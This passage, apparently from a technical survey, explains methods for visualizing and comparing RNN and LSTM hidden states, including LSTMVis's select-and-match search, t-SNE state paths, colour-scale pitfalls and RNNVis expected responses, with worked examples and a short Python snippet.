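Superposition works well for one or a few units. If the user draws a grammatical-number unit for "The key near the gate" and "The keys near the gate" on the same axes, the point where the two lines separate is easy to see. But the two texts share a token axis, so their tokens must be aligned correctly. Plotting 650 units for both texts would also produce 1,300 overlapping lines. Overlaid heat maps are worse, because the two colours in each cell blend into a third. One study that L'Yi and colleagues review found them hard to compare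 for this reason.

Explicit encoding makes small differences visible because the program computes them, but it discards the original values. If one unit rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and another from −0.2 to 0.2, both show a difference of 0.4, although only the second changed sign. A unit at 0.9 in both texts shows no difference, just like a unit at 0 in both, so someone looking for a quotation unit with two texts that are both inside quotation marks would not see it. Subtraction also makes alignment mistakes look like findings. Gleicher gives the example of off-by-one errors, which are trivial but can produce a large computed difference.

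A program can also draw relationships other than the difference. Gleicher's sensor example includes a time warp, with one series along each axis. A similar grid for hidden states could show in each cell the distance between the state after token $i$ of one text and the state after token $j$ of the other. The user could then see several plausible alignments before choosing one. The grid has a cell for every pair of tokens, so it suits sentences better than chapters.

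To compare more than two texts by subtraction, a user has to choose a reference to subtract from the others. In the design with four conditions, where the subject and the intervening noun can each be singular or plural, a user might choose the condition with two singular nouns. The difference for the condition with two plural nouns then combines the effects of changing the subject and changing the intervening noun. To see the subject's effect when the intervening noun is plural, the user needs a different reference. Gleicher describes systems that let users switch references for this purpose.

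Combining layouts avoids some of these problems. A user can draw a unit's values for both texts and put the difference underneath, using the difference to find where to look and the original values to see what happened there. In user studies that L'Yi and colleagues summarise, such combinations made comparisons of network diagrams faster and more accurate than a single layout did. No layout was best for every task, though. Switching between two bar charts with an animation helped people find the largest difference, while mirrored charts placed side by side were better for comparing overall correlation. These charts and diagrams were much simpler than a plot of a 650-unit state, so the results are only a rough guide.

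### Heat maps

A heat map of hidden states has a row for each unit and a column for each token, and the colour of each cell shows that unit's activation at that token. Heat maps are the usual way to show complete state vectors. An early prototype of LSTMVis used one, but Strobelt and colleagues dropped the heat map.

Heat maps use colour to show the most important quantity, the value itself, but people judge shades much less precisely than the height of a point against an axis, so 0.5 and 0.6 may look the same. Heat maps also get too tall when there are many units. Even at one pixel per row, which is too thin to follow, two stacked maps of 650 units are 1,300 pixels high, more than an ordinary 1,080-pixel screen can show.

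The third problem is that the units are numbered arbitrarily, but readers group rows that touch. Three neighbouring red rows look like a group with a joint function. These problems are not very serious when the user is comparing ten units they have already selected, and they matter most when the heat map is supposed to be the overview.

### One line per unit

LSTMVis replaced the heat map with a parallel coordinates plot, in which each data item is a line that crosses a row of vertical axes. Strobelt and colleagues made each unit a line and each token an axis, so a line's height at a word is that unit's activation after the model reads that word. All the units share the same axes, so renumbering the units doesn't change the plot. Readers judge values by position instead of colour.

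The plot worked well on an artificial language. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units on strings of parentheses nested up to four deep, with digits showing the current depth. Even with every line visible, they could see that the hidden states changed mostly at the parentheses.

Larger states are harder to read. Strobelt and colleagues found the plot difficult to analyse as a whole above about 500 units, and Ming and colleagues consider the design unsuitable for hundreds or thousands of units. Most lines also crowd around zero, and an early version of LSTMVis shaded the background to show how many there were. Strobelt and colleagues tried to reduce the number of lines automatically, by pruning units or reducing the number of dimensions, but decided against it because losing the direct connection to the data made the results harder to interpret. Instead, the user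 filters the units by selecting a range of words and an activation threshold.

Filtering is even more important when comparing two texts, because each unit then needs two lines. The lines of two units meet wherever the units have the same value at a token, and without highlighting, the user can't tell which line is which after that point. The sloping segments between tokens can also mislead. The network has no state between one token and the next, so a long diagonal doesn't represent a gradual change.

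### Paths of the whole state

A tool can also draw the whole hidden state as a single moving point instead of drawing individual units. Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021) did this in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states in recurrent neural networks* for an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network had one layer of 100 units and an accuracy of 85 percent. They recorded its state after every word of 100 reviews and reduced each state to two coordinates with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a method designed to keep near neighbours together.

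t-SNE turns the distances from state $h_i$ to all the other states into a set of neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It then moves points on the plane until the neighbour probabilities computed from their positions match the original ones as closely as possible. Each state has its own width $\sigma_i$, which is smaller where states are dense and larger where they are sparse.

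Garcia and colleagues colour each point by the answer the classifier would give if the review ended at that word, from pink for negative through grey to blue for positive. Lines connect a review's successive states into a path. A separate bar chart shows the distance between successive states in the original 100 dimensions, and the user can set a threshold so that only words causing large jumps appear along the path.

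In one positive review, the path started in a neutral region, and "powerful" was the first word to move the classification clearly to positive. The words "wonderfully", "strong" and "fascinating" each caused a particularly large jump. In another review, the prediction jumped to highly positive when the network processed the name of the actress Kristy Swanson, although nothing earlier in the sentence indicated a positive opinion. The prediction later changed to negative, which was correct. Garcia and colleagues regard the jump as an undesirable bias. A good follow-up would be to test a minimal pair by replacing the name with another and comparing the paths.

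Both versions of the review would have to be in the same t-SNE run. Separate runs can arrange the same states quite differently, so the positions of paths in different maps can't be compared. Standard t-SNE also has no formula for adding a new sentence to a finished map.

Even within one map, the length of a line is an unreliable measure of the original distance. Garcia and colleagues point to a long pink line that suggests a large jump, although the bar chart shows that a blue line elsewhere in the path covers a greater distance. This happens because $\sigma_i$ adapts to the local density, so the same original distance can appear long in a crowded region and short in an empty one. The bar chart is more reliable for judging the size of a jump.

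The projection also hides individual units, so a path can show that a word changed the state but not which units changed. A feature stored in a single unit may hardly affect the path. For example, if two states differ by 0.2 in each of 649 units and by 1.4 in the one unit that stores grammatical number, the distance between them is about 5.28, compared with 5.10 without the number unit.

Strobelt and colleagues had tried projections for LSTMVis and found that these global overviews did little to reveal interpretable patterns in large datasets. This doesn't really contradict the result on film reviews. When a classifier has one output, that output is an obvious quantity for ordering its states, and in the map by Garcia and colleagues the states do run continuously from negative to positive. A language model predicts the next word from thousands of options, so there is no reason to expect its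 states to fall along one line.

### States coloured by what they predict

Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019), in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, also treat the state as a whole, but colour it by the words it makes likely. They colour every vector in the network this way, including gates, cell states and outputs, so a user can compare vectors even when their raw numbers are unrelated.

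They start with a finished language model and record 17 kinds of vector. One is the word embedding. The other 16 are eight from each of the two LSTM layers: the three gates, the candidate, the part of the old cell state that survives the forget gate, the new part that the input gate lets through, the cell state and the output. For each kind they train a separate linear classifier to predict the next word. For a vector $v$ of kind $\gamma$, its output is

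$$G(\gamma, v) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\gamma v + b_\gamma)$$

To choose the rectangle's colour, the program takes the most probable words in this distribution, up to 10 percent of the vocabulary, or about 1,480 words. Each word already has a colour for its part of speech. The program adds up the probabilities for each colour and picks the colour with the largest total. It then mixes in white, adding more when that total is smaller. If verbs have 90 percent of the probability, the rectangle is a strong purple, and at 50 percent it is much paler. A small bar chart next to it shows the top few words.

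Sawatzky and colleagues tried this on a sentence beginning with a quotation, "we stand in solidarity," followed by "she emphasized". After the network had read "she", the surviving part of the old cell state still pointed weakly towards a noun, while the new part pointed towards a verb. Their sum, the new cell state, also pointed towards a verb, so the new input outweighed the old content. One token earlier, at the closing quotation mark, the old content had outweighed the new input. A heat map or line plot would not show this without much further work, because it depends on what the vectors mean for the prediction.

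The colours are only as good as the classifiers, which vary enormously in quality. The classifier for the second layer's output reached a perplexity of 70, close to the language model's 66.5. For the second layer's cell state and the part of the previous cell state that was kept, perplexity was several orders of magnitude higher than for any other vector. Sawatzky and colleagues explain that these vectors hold information for later use, which the output gate must filter before it can support a prediction. That is probably only part of the reason. A classifier that ignored the state and gave all 14,787 words the same probability would have a perplexity of 14,787, so a much higher figure points to a badly fitted classifier that gives high probability to the wrong words. The large values that a cell state can reach may have contributed.

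The method is weakest on the vector that LSTMVis users were advised to record. It also hides information that the network has stored for later use. For example, "The key" and "The keys" could produce nearly the same colour because "near" or "of" is likely to follow both, even though the cell state already differs between singular and plural. Sawatzky and colleagues mention that the classifier could instead predict the word at a different time step. A classifier for the word several steps ahead might expose this difference.

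### Colour scales

Plotting programs often scale colours separately for each picture, giving the strongest colour to that picture's largest value. Each picture then uses the full range of colours, but the same colour can stand for different values in different pictures, which can make comparisons misleading. The table below gives made-up cell-state values for one unit at three tokens in three texts. The percentages show the colour strength when each text has its own scale, from 0 to its maximum, and when all three share a scale from 0 to 2.

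| Text | Values | Own scale | Shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 50%, 100%, 75% | 10%, 20%, 15% |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | 50%, 100%, 75% | 20%, 40%, 30% |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 | 10%, 20%, 100% | 10%, 20%, 100% |

With separate scales, texts 1 and 2 look identical even though every value in text 2 is twice as large. Texts 1 and 3 look completely different at the first two tokens, where their values are the same, because text 3 contains a single large value later on. Cell states are prone to this problem because they have no upper limit.

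The shared scale removes both errors, but the large value now makes everything else pale. One solution is to cut the scale off at, say, 1 and mark the cells that exceed it. Another is to colour by tanh(c), as Karpathy and colleagues did, which gives every picture the same range from −1 to 1. But tanh hides differences between large values, turning 2 into 0.96 and 4 into 0.999, so a unit that counts tokens would seem to stop counting early. For values with both signs, zero should also have the same neutral colour in every panel.

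Line plots have the same problem with their vertical axes. Strobelt and colleagues added automatic axis ranges to LSTMVis so users could switch between data with very different activations, such as the outputs of convolutional layers. This helps when looking at one passage, but someone comparing two passages in separate windows should check that the axes match. L'Yi and colleagues report that almost all the papers with side-by-side charts in their review kept something consistent between the charts, such as colours, sizes or coordinates.

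Difference maps need a fixed colour range even more. If the program scales the colours to the largest difference in view, and only the texts' shared opening is in view, a rounding error of one ten-millionth can appear in full red.

Colour scales also matter when comparing models. Ming and colleagues compared a simple recurrent network with an LSTM and saw much stronger colours for the simple network. They took this to mean that it responds more strongly to each word, but that inference holds only if both pictures use the same colour scale. The pictures also show different quantities, changes in the hidden state for the simple network and changes in the cell state for the LSTM.

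### Sorting the units

Because the order of hidden units has no meaning, a user can sort them by how much they differ between two texts. This brings the interesting units to the top and makes the heat map change smoothly from red to blue. Sorting would produce the same smooth change with any numbers, so the gradient alone isn't evidence of structure in the hidden states.

Suppose a network has 650 units and none of them stores the feature under study. The particular words in the test sentences still push each unit up or down a little. If the resulting average differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, about 30 units will differ by more than 0.2. In the original order, these units are scattered through the map, roughly one in every 22 rows. Sorting the rows by difference puts about 15 of them in a solid red band at the top and 15 in a solid blue band at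 the bottom. The top 15 have an average difference of about 0.24, and a reader could easily mistake the bands for evidence that these units store the feature.

Accidental differences between sequences are easier to mistake for a real memory of the feature in recurrent networks, because these networks carry their state forward. If a user sorts the units by their difference at one token, the same units will usually differ at the next few tokens as well. With a forget gate of 0.9 and no relevant new input, a cell-state difference of 0.24 is still 0.14 five tokens later. The accidental differences therefore form long horizontal bands, as a real memory would.

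Ordering the units with one set of sentences and drawing the picture with another avoids this problem. In the example, the same 15 units would average about 0 in new sentences and the band would disappear, whereas a unit that really tracks number would stay near the top. All panels also need the same unit order. If the program sorts the units separately for each text, every panel will run smoothly from high to low, and any two texts will look alike even though their top rows belong to different units.

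RNNVis contains an example of sorting that mostly avoids this problem. Ming and colleagues sorted the 600 units in an LSTM's last layer by their average response to the word "he", then overlaid the responses to "she" and "for" in the same order. The sorting produced the slope for "he", so that slope isn't evidence about the network. But the responses to "she" weren't used in the sorting and still followed nearly the same slope, while the responses to "for" had a very different pattern. This supports the conclusion that the network responds similarly to the two pronouns.

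### Tools that compare outputs

Some side-by-side tools do not show internal states. LMDIFF, by Strobelt and colleagues, superimposes two models' token probabilities as stepped lines and explicitly encodes the difference by colouring the text on a scale from red through white to blue.

LMDIFF can also compare ranks, where rank 1 is the token that the model considered most likely. Strobelt and colleagues wanted the difference between ranks 1 and 5 to count for more than the difference between 44 and 60, so one version of the measure treats every rank above 50 as 50. On one common-sense question, GPT-2 ranked the correct answer third and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, ranked the answer 466th. The difference is 463 without the limit and 47 with it. The tool also searches a corpus for the texts on which two models differ most.

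None of these measures depends on a Transformer's internal structure, so the same comparison would work for two recurrent models. It would not replace displays of hidden states, because two models can give a word the same probability for different reasons, and a model can store a fact for twenty tokens before it affects any probability. Strobelt and colleagues present LMDIFF as a way to form hypotheses, which the user must then test statistically. They mention it alongside broader frameworks, such as the Language Interpretability Tool, that collect methods from earlier tools so that others can combine and extend them.

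## Searching a corpus for the same activity pattern

A side-by-side display requires someone to choose a second text. A user who suspects that a few units track noun phrases can write test sentences, but those will contain only the cases the user thought of. In LSTMVis, the user marks a phrase, and the program searches a corpus of perhaps a million tokens for other passages in which the same units are active. If those passages have something in common, the user has a hypothesis about what the units represent.

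Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*, call the two steps select and match. They arrived at the procedure after building seven interactive prototypes. In one, users marked a range of permitted values on the vertical axis at every token. This was tedious for long phrases and felt disconnected from the text, so the final version has a single threshold for all units, and users select the words directly.

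### Selecting a phrase

The user drags across the words from token $a$ to token $b$ and sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit counts as "on" if its activation is at or above the threshold at every token in the range. The selected set is

$$S_1 = \{c : h_{t,c} \geq \ell \text{ for all } a \leq t \leq b\}$$

where $h_{t,c}$ is the activation of unit $c$ after token $t$. (Strobelt and colleagues write $h$ for whichever vector the user has exported, including the cell state.) A single value below the threshold is enough to exclude a unit, so extending the selection by a word can remove units from the set but never add any.

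The user can also require the units to be off at the token just before the phrase, the token just after it, or both. These limits exclude units that were on during the phrase only because they stay on for a whole paragraph.

The table gives made-up activations for six units in "lost the old key yesterday", where the user has selected "the old key".

| Unit | lost | the | old | key | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
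| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.3, units 2, 3, 4 and 5 are on throughout the phrase. Requiring them to be off at "lost" removes unit 3, which leaves {2, 4, 5}. Requiring them to be off at "yesterday" as well removes unit 4. Here is the selected set at four thresholds:

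| Threshold | No limits | Off before | Off before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {5} | none |
| 0.3 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | {2, 4, 5} | {2, 5} |
| 0.6 | {2, 5} | {2, 5} | {2, 5} |
| 0.8 | none | none | none |

Raising the threshold can only shrink the set when there are no limits, but with limits it can also enlarge the set, because a higher threshold makes it easier for a unit to count as off at the neighbouring tokens. With the limit on the left, the set grows from one unit to three as the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3, then falls back to two. A user who moves the slider until the set looks tidy may therefore pass several quite different sets.

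By default, the LSTMVis server passes every activation through tanh and compares the result with a threshold of 0.3. Tanh barely changes small values, so a cell state has to reach about 0.31 to pass this threshold. But it compresses large values, which makes it hard to set a threshold for a unit that counts. To find only the places where the count is at least 3, a user must set the threshold between 0.964 (the tanh of 2) and 0.995 (the tanh of 3). Switching the transformation off avoids this. It also makes sense to switch it off for the hidden state $h$, whose coordinates already lie between −1 and 1. A second tanh squeezes them below 0.77, so a threshold of 0.8 would select nothing.

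Before searching, the user can preview the pattern in the nearby text. Bars under the words show what share of the active units at each visible token belongs to the selected set. Grey lines mark where each selected unit stays on. The user can drop individual units from the set or filter out very short bursts of activity.

### Ranking the candidates

For the match step, Strobelt and colleagues apply the selection rule to other ranges of the corpus. For a candidate range, $S_2$ is the set of all units that are on throughout it. The program ranks candidates by three criteria in order:

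1. the size of the overlap, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$, with larger overlaps first;
2. the size of the union, $|S_1 \cup S_2|$, with smaller unions first, which penalises units that are on in the candidate but not in the selection;
3. the length of the range, $b - a$.

The paper does not specify whether shorter or longer ranges win the last tiebreak.

A unit is on throughout a range exactly when its lowest value there is at or above the threshold, so the lowest values are enough to compute the ranking. The next table gives made-up lowest values for three candidate ranges and compares each candidate with the selected set {2, 4, 5} at a threshold of 0.3. Units 1 and 3 are off in all three ranges, and every unit is off just before each range begins.

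| Candidate | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | S2 | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | {2, 4, 5} | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | {2, 4, 5, 6} | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | {2, 4} | 2 | 3 |

The order is A, B, C. A and B rank above C because they have all three selected units on, and A ranks above B because B has an extra unit on. C has a smaller union than B but still ranks below it, because the program uses the union only to break ties in overlap.

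Because LSTMVis ranks candidates by overlap first, a fourth candidate with units 2, 4 and 5 on together with 200 others would rank above C, which misses one selected unit but has no extra ones. A common alternative, the Jaccard index, divides the overlap by the union. It would give C a score of 2/3 and the fourth candidate 3/203, or about 0.015. LSTMVis does list candidates with many extra units after those that also have every selected unit on but fewer extra ones. When they do appear, the user might not notice the extra units, because the colours in the results show only the overlap with the selected units.

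The rule also explains why a three-word selection can retrieve a ten-word match. Shortening a range can add units to $S_2$ but never remove them, because each unit has fewer tokens at which it could drop below the threshold. If units 2, 4 and 5 are on for ten tokens in a row, every range inside those ten tokens has an overlap of 3 and a union at least as large as the full stretch's. Without limits, then, no part of the stretch ranks above the whole on the first two criteria.

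### Searching a million tokens

A corpus of one million tokens contains about 500 billion ranges, so the program can't score each one. Strobelt and colleagues keep only the ranges in which a minimum number of the selected units are over the threshold, and they find these ranges by run-length encoding.

Run-length encoding stores a sequence as a list of unbroken runs, so the program needs only the positions at which unit 2 switches on and off, rather than a million values. For example, if unit 2 is on from token 10 to token 14, unit 4 from 11 to 14, and unit 5 from 10 to 12, the runs overlap in three ranges: units 2 and 5 on tokens 10 to 12, units 2 and 4 on 11 to 14, and all three on 11 and 12. With a minimum of two units, these are the only candidates in this part of the corpus. The program can then look up the remaining units for these ranges to compute $S_2$ in full. This method helps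 most when the selected units are rarely on, because units that are on half the time leave a great many candidates.

In the same example, if the user applies the left limit, which requires the selected units to be off just before the phrase, $S_2$ includes only units that were off just before the candidate. Tokens 11 and 12 have all three units on, but units 2 and 5 were already on at token 10, so only unit 4 counts. The best candidate is now tokens 10 to 12, with an overlap of 2. The limit is strict because a passage gets the full overlap only if every selected unit switches on at the same token, and a one-token delay in a single unit lowers the overlap by 1. By default, a match request to the LSTMVis server applies the left limit but not the right one.

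The server has two search modes, "fast" (the default) and "precise". The fast mode seems adequate for browsing, but the precise mode is safer for supporting a claim that some kind of passage never matches.

### Reading the matches

The program shows the top 50 matches as rows of text, aligned on the match, with ten tokens of context on each side by default. The background colour of each word can show how many of the selected units are on at that word. Any annotations appear beside the text as further rows of coloured cells. If the matches line up with cells of one colour, the user can see this without reading all 50 passages. A histogram shows the lengths of the matches, and clicking a bar restricts the list to matches of that length.

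The match request that Strobelt defines in *lstm_server.py* contains the unit numbers, the threshold, the transformation, the limits and an optional length, but no text, so the search does not use the words the user selected. If the user selects "the old key" and gets back "a new roof", the network's state was similar for both phrases. This makes the results more informative than those of an ordinary text search. Still, the state depends heavily on the word the network has just read, so a list full of phrases with "the" might only mean that some units respond to "the".

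A separate search box looks for words, so the user can test a hypothesis suggested by a search on units. If that search returns mostly noun phrases, for example, the user can enter a noun phrase that was not among the results and see whether the same units are on there too.

### Brackets, noun phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the method on the LSTM they had trained on their artificial language of parentheses and depth digits. They selected "( 4", the start of the fourth level, and found several units that were on for it. The same units were also on for other fourth-level stretches nearby, including "( 4 4 4" and an empty pair of parentheses.

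The empty pair is the most useful of these. Each digit gives the current depth, so a unit that was on at every 4 might only be detecting the digit. An empty pair contains no digit, so a unit that is on there must get the depth from the preceding parentheses. Storing the depth is also useful to the network, since the language does not allow another opening parenthesis at depth four. Strobelt and colleagues treat the result as a proof of concept, and it agrees with earlier findings that recurrent networks can learn simple nested languages.

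Their second model was a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text that linguists have annotated with grammatical structure. They selected "a very marked improvement" and required the units to switch off at the end. The matches were all noun phrases, and they began with different words. They then selected a range starting with "has invited", without requiring the units to switch off at the end, and got back the beginnings of various verb phrases. In other searches, noun phrases retrieved almost only noun phrases, and the openings of verb phrases retrieved mainly verb phrases. The network had seen no grammatical labels in training.

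Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis, so they followed it up outside the tool. They computed the selected set for every multi-word phrase in the annotated part of the corpus, representing each phrase as a list of on and off values. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and plotted the phrases in two dimensions. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate areas. The analysis did not use the labels, which only determined the colours of the points, so the separation could not have come from them.

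This is better evidence than any list of matches because it covers the whole annotated set, not just the best 50. The reason the two groups separate is less clear. Long phrases tend to have smaller selected sets, because a unit must stay on for more tokens to be selected, so noun phrases and verb phrases could separate in the plot if their typical lengths differ. Their first words could also separate them, since noun phrases often start with "the" or "a" and verb phrases with "has" or "will". Plotting only three-word phrases would remove the effect of length. Making the same plot from the word embeddings, before any recurrent processing, would show how much of the separation comes from the words alone.

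In the third example, Strobelt and colleagues collected 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and trained an LSTM to predict the next chord. A single unit was often enough to track a progression. One unit followed I–V–vi–IV, which in C major is C, G, A minor, F. It switched on when the progression began and off when it resolved, and it stayed on through versions of different lengths. Other units followed the I–vi–IV–V pattern of many 1950s songs or the opening of Pachelbel's Canon. The model read raw chord names, so the same progression in another key was a different series of tokens. A unit that followed a progression in every key would therefore represent something more abstract than a memorised list of names. A user could test for this by selecting the progression in one key and checking whether the matches include it in other keys.

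In text, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units with a clear meaning, except for units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas. This fits Karpathy's rough estimate that one unit in twenty was interpretable in character-level networks, and the exceptions resemble the units he and his colleagues had visualized. Each of these punctuation marks is a specific token that can switch a unit on or off. The evidence for noun phrases came from sets of units, so for language it is more useful to start a search with a whole set than with a single unit.

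### How the threshold changes the matches

Raising the threshold changes both the selected set and the set for every candidate, so the ranking can change completely. At 0.6, the selection "the old key" leaves only units 2 and 5. The three candidates from the ranking example now look like this:

| Candidate | S2 at 0.6 | Overlap with {2, 5} | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 2 |
| B | {2, 5} | 2 | 2 |
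| C | {2, 4} | 1 | 3 |

Candidate A ranked first at a threshold of 0.3 but now ranks last, even though the network and the text are the same. Its selected units had values of 0.4 and 0.5, so they counted as on at 0.3 but count as off at the new threshold.

Users have noticed that the activation threshold is difficult to choose. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / hendrikstrobelt/lstmvis issues and pull requests* lists an issue titled "Choosing Activation values as threshold". No single value is correct, so a reasonable precaution is to repeat the search at several thresholds, say 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and to trust a hypothesis only if the matches keep supporting it.

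Using one threshold for every unit is also crude, because units have different ranges. At a threshold of 0.3, a unit that varies between 0.0 and 0.2 is never on, even if it switches perfectly with quotation marks, and a unit that varies between 0.5 and 0.9 is always on, even if its variation within that range encodes the feature. Rescaling each unit by its own mean and standard deviation before export would make the units more comparable, although "on" would then mean "high for this unit".

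A more obvious gap is that the selection misses strongly negative values. Unit 6 in the first table responds to "the old key" more strongly than any other unit, with values down to −0.9, yet it is not selected at any of the thresholds. The sign of a unit is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect features to appear mainly as positive values. If a unit stores singular as −0.7 and plural as 0.7, a user would find it by selecting a plural subject but not a singular one.

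LSTMVis includes a tool that fixes this by splitting units into positive and negative parts. The negative part of unit 6 has the values 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so it joins the selected set at a threshold of 0.3 and passes both limits. The user has to run the conversion and then declare the data as unsigned in the configuration file. Otherwise, a unit's absence from the selected set is very weak evidence that it doesn't respond to the phrase.

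Splitting the units doesn't help when the network spreads a feature across many units and changes each one only slightly. Suppose plural subjects raise 100 units by 0.1 each. The state moves a distance of 1.0, as far as if a single unit had changed by 1.0, but each unit that starts near zero stays well below a threshold of 0.3. A search that compared whole state vectors by distance could detect the shift, but every other difference between passages would also affect the results, and the user would no longer get a short list of units. Strobelt and colleagues suggested exploring other matching criteria in future work.

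A match request also covers only one recorded array, usually one layer. If a feature uses three units in the first layer and two in the second, the user has to either search twice and compare the lists by hand or join the layers into one array before export. Searching several layers at once is an open feature request on the issue list.

### What the top 50 matches leave out

The matches show what a pattern retrieves. They don't show how often the feature occurs without the pattern. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 noun phrases and 100,000 other phrases, and a selected set of units is fully on in 2,000 of them:

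| | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | 1,900 | 98,100 |
| Other phrases | 100 | 99,900 |

The pattern appears in only 2 percent of noun phrases, so it must represent something narrower, perhaps noun phrases that begin with "a" and follow a verb. But 95 percent of the passages with the pattern are noun phrases, and the top 50 could easily all be noun phrases. A user who reads those 50 rows would probably conclude that these units represent noun phrases in general, unless they notice something else the rows have in common.

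The table also gives the rate expected by chance. Half of all phrases in this corpus are noun phrases, so 50 phrases picked at random would include about 25. A list with 30 noun phrases would be unremarkable. The list Strobelt and colleagues found was almost entirely noun phrases, which is far above the chance rate. For a rarer feature, such as a quotation inside a quotation, even ten matches out of 50 would be striking.

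To fill in all four cells of such a table, the user needs annotations for the whole corpus and a short script, because the viewer displays only the best matches. Without annotations, a quicker check is to draw 50 passages at random from everything that passes the match criteria. The top-ranked matches are the cleanest cases by design, and a random sample would show whether the hypothesis still holds for ordinary ones. The user also needs to watch for repetition, particularly in newspaper text, where 50 matches might include the same stock phrase 20 times.

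Even if the pattern and the feature always occurred together, leaving two cells of the table empty, we would not know whether the network uses these units. Finding out requires intervening on them.

### Use since release

Strobelt and colleagues put an early version online in 2016 with a demonstration server, a video and the source code. The journal version of their paper, published in 2018, reports that after 300 days the project had about 400 stars on GitHub and more than 95 people had made their own copies to modify. Strobelt and colleagues consider this reasonable interest for such a specialised tool.

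They also found documented uses of the tool by other researchers. One group examined a model that predicts the next step in a business process, and another studied vague language in website privacy policies. Interest was growing in biology and genomics. A high-school student wrote that they were using the tool to learn about recurrent networks, a use its developers had not planned for. The developers made several design changes in response to comments on the website, requests on GitHub and conversations at presentations.

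Strobelt and colleagues recommend that others running a study like this publicise the tool, run a demonstration server, release well-documented code and make feedback easy. The approach worked well for improving the software, but it doesn't measure whether people who use LSTMVis reach correct conclusions about their models. A different study could test that, for example by asking participants to look for a feature in a network where the experimenters already know the relevant units.

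Interest in the program continued after the study, and development went on for a few years. Ecosyste.ms' *Visualization Toolbox for Long Short Term Memory networks (LSTMs)*, an October 2024 record of the repository, lists 1,211 stars and 254 copies. The last change to the code was on 19 November 2021. The permissive licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the program.

By late 2024, a newcomer would have had trouble getting started with LSTMVis. Its instructions specify Python 3.7 or later and offer two example datasets, the children's books and a small set of bracket strings. The issue list at Ecosyste.ms had open reports that both were inaccessible, and the one about the brackets was about three years old. In another open report, more than six years old, a user wrote that the match view didn't work, though this may have been a problem with that user's installation. An automated proposal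 to update one of the program's dependencies had also been waiting for more than three years.

The search itself is easy to rebuild. If `H` is an array of recorded states with a row for each token and a column for each unit, a few lines of Python give the selected set for tokens `a` to `b`, the set for a candidate from `i` to `j`, and the candidate's score, with the left limit applied to both:

```python
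on = H >= threshold
S1 = on[a:b+1].all(axis=0) & ~on[a-1]
S2 = on[i:j+1].all(axis=0) & ~on[i-1]
score = ((S1 & S2).sum(), -(S1 | S2).sum())
```

Sorting the candidates by score, highest first, gives the paper's order except for the tiebreak on length. Neither range can start at the first token of the corpus, because the limit requires a token before it. For a corpus of a few thousand tokens and ranges of up to 20 tokens, a plain loop over all candidates is fast enough without the run-length step. A custom version can also replace the score with the Jaccard index, set a separate threshold for each unit, or print a random sample of matches instead of the top 50.

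## Ranking units by their average response to words

A search in LSTMVis starts from one phrase, so it doesn't show what a whole layer responds to. Ming and colleagues built RNNVis to show this by measuring how much each word changes each unit. In their experiments, a word usually changed almost every unit, and a unit could respond strongly to a set of words. A layer of 600 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words give six million pairs, too many to inspect individually.

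### The expected response

For an LSTM, the response of unit $k$ at token $t$ is the change in its cell state, $\Delta c_{t,k} = c_{t,k} - c_{t-1,k}$. The same word can produce different changes in different places, because the gates and the candidate also depend on the previous state. Ming and colleagues therefore average over all $n_w$ occurrences of a word $w$ and call the result the expected response:

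$$\hat{s}_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} \Delta c_{t,k}$$

RNNVis describes a unit by listing the words with the largest expected responses, ignoring the sign. The table shows made-up changes in one unit at four occurrences each of "she" and "for".

| Occurrence | Change at "she" | Change at "for" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.0 |

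Suppose the first row comes from the sentence "she waited for him". The unit rises by 0.3 at both "she" and "for", so a user who saw only this sentence would conclude that it responds to them in the same way. The averages show that it usually rises at "she" and has no consistent response to "for".

Four occurrences of a word are too few for a reliable average. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of four has a standard error of 0.15, and the average of 900 has a standard error of 0.01. In their study of language models, Ming and colleagues computed the averages only on the test set, so their averages for rare words are probably noisy.

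A large expected response doesn't always mean that the unit has stored something about the word. Rearranging the LSTM's update rule gives

$$\Delta c_{t,k} = i_{t,k}\, \tilde{c}_{t,k} - (1 - f_{t,k})\, c_{t-1,k}$$

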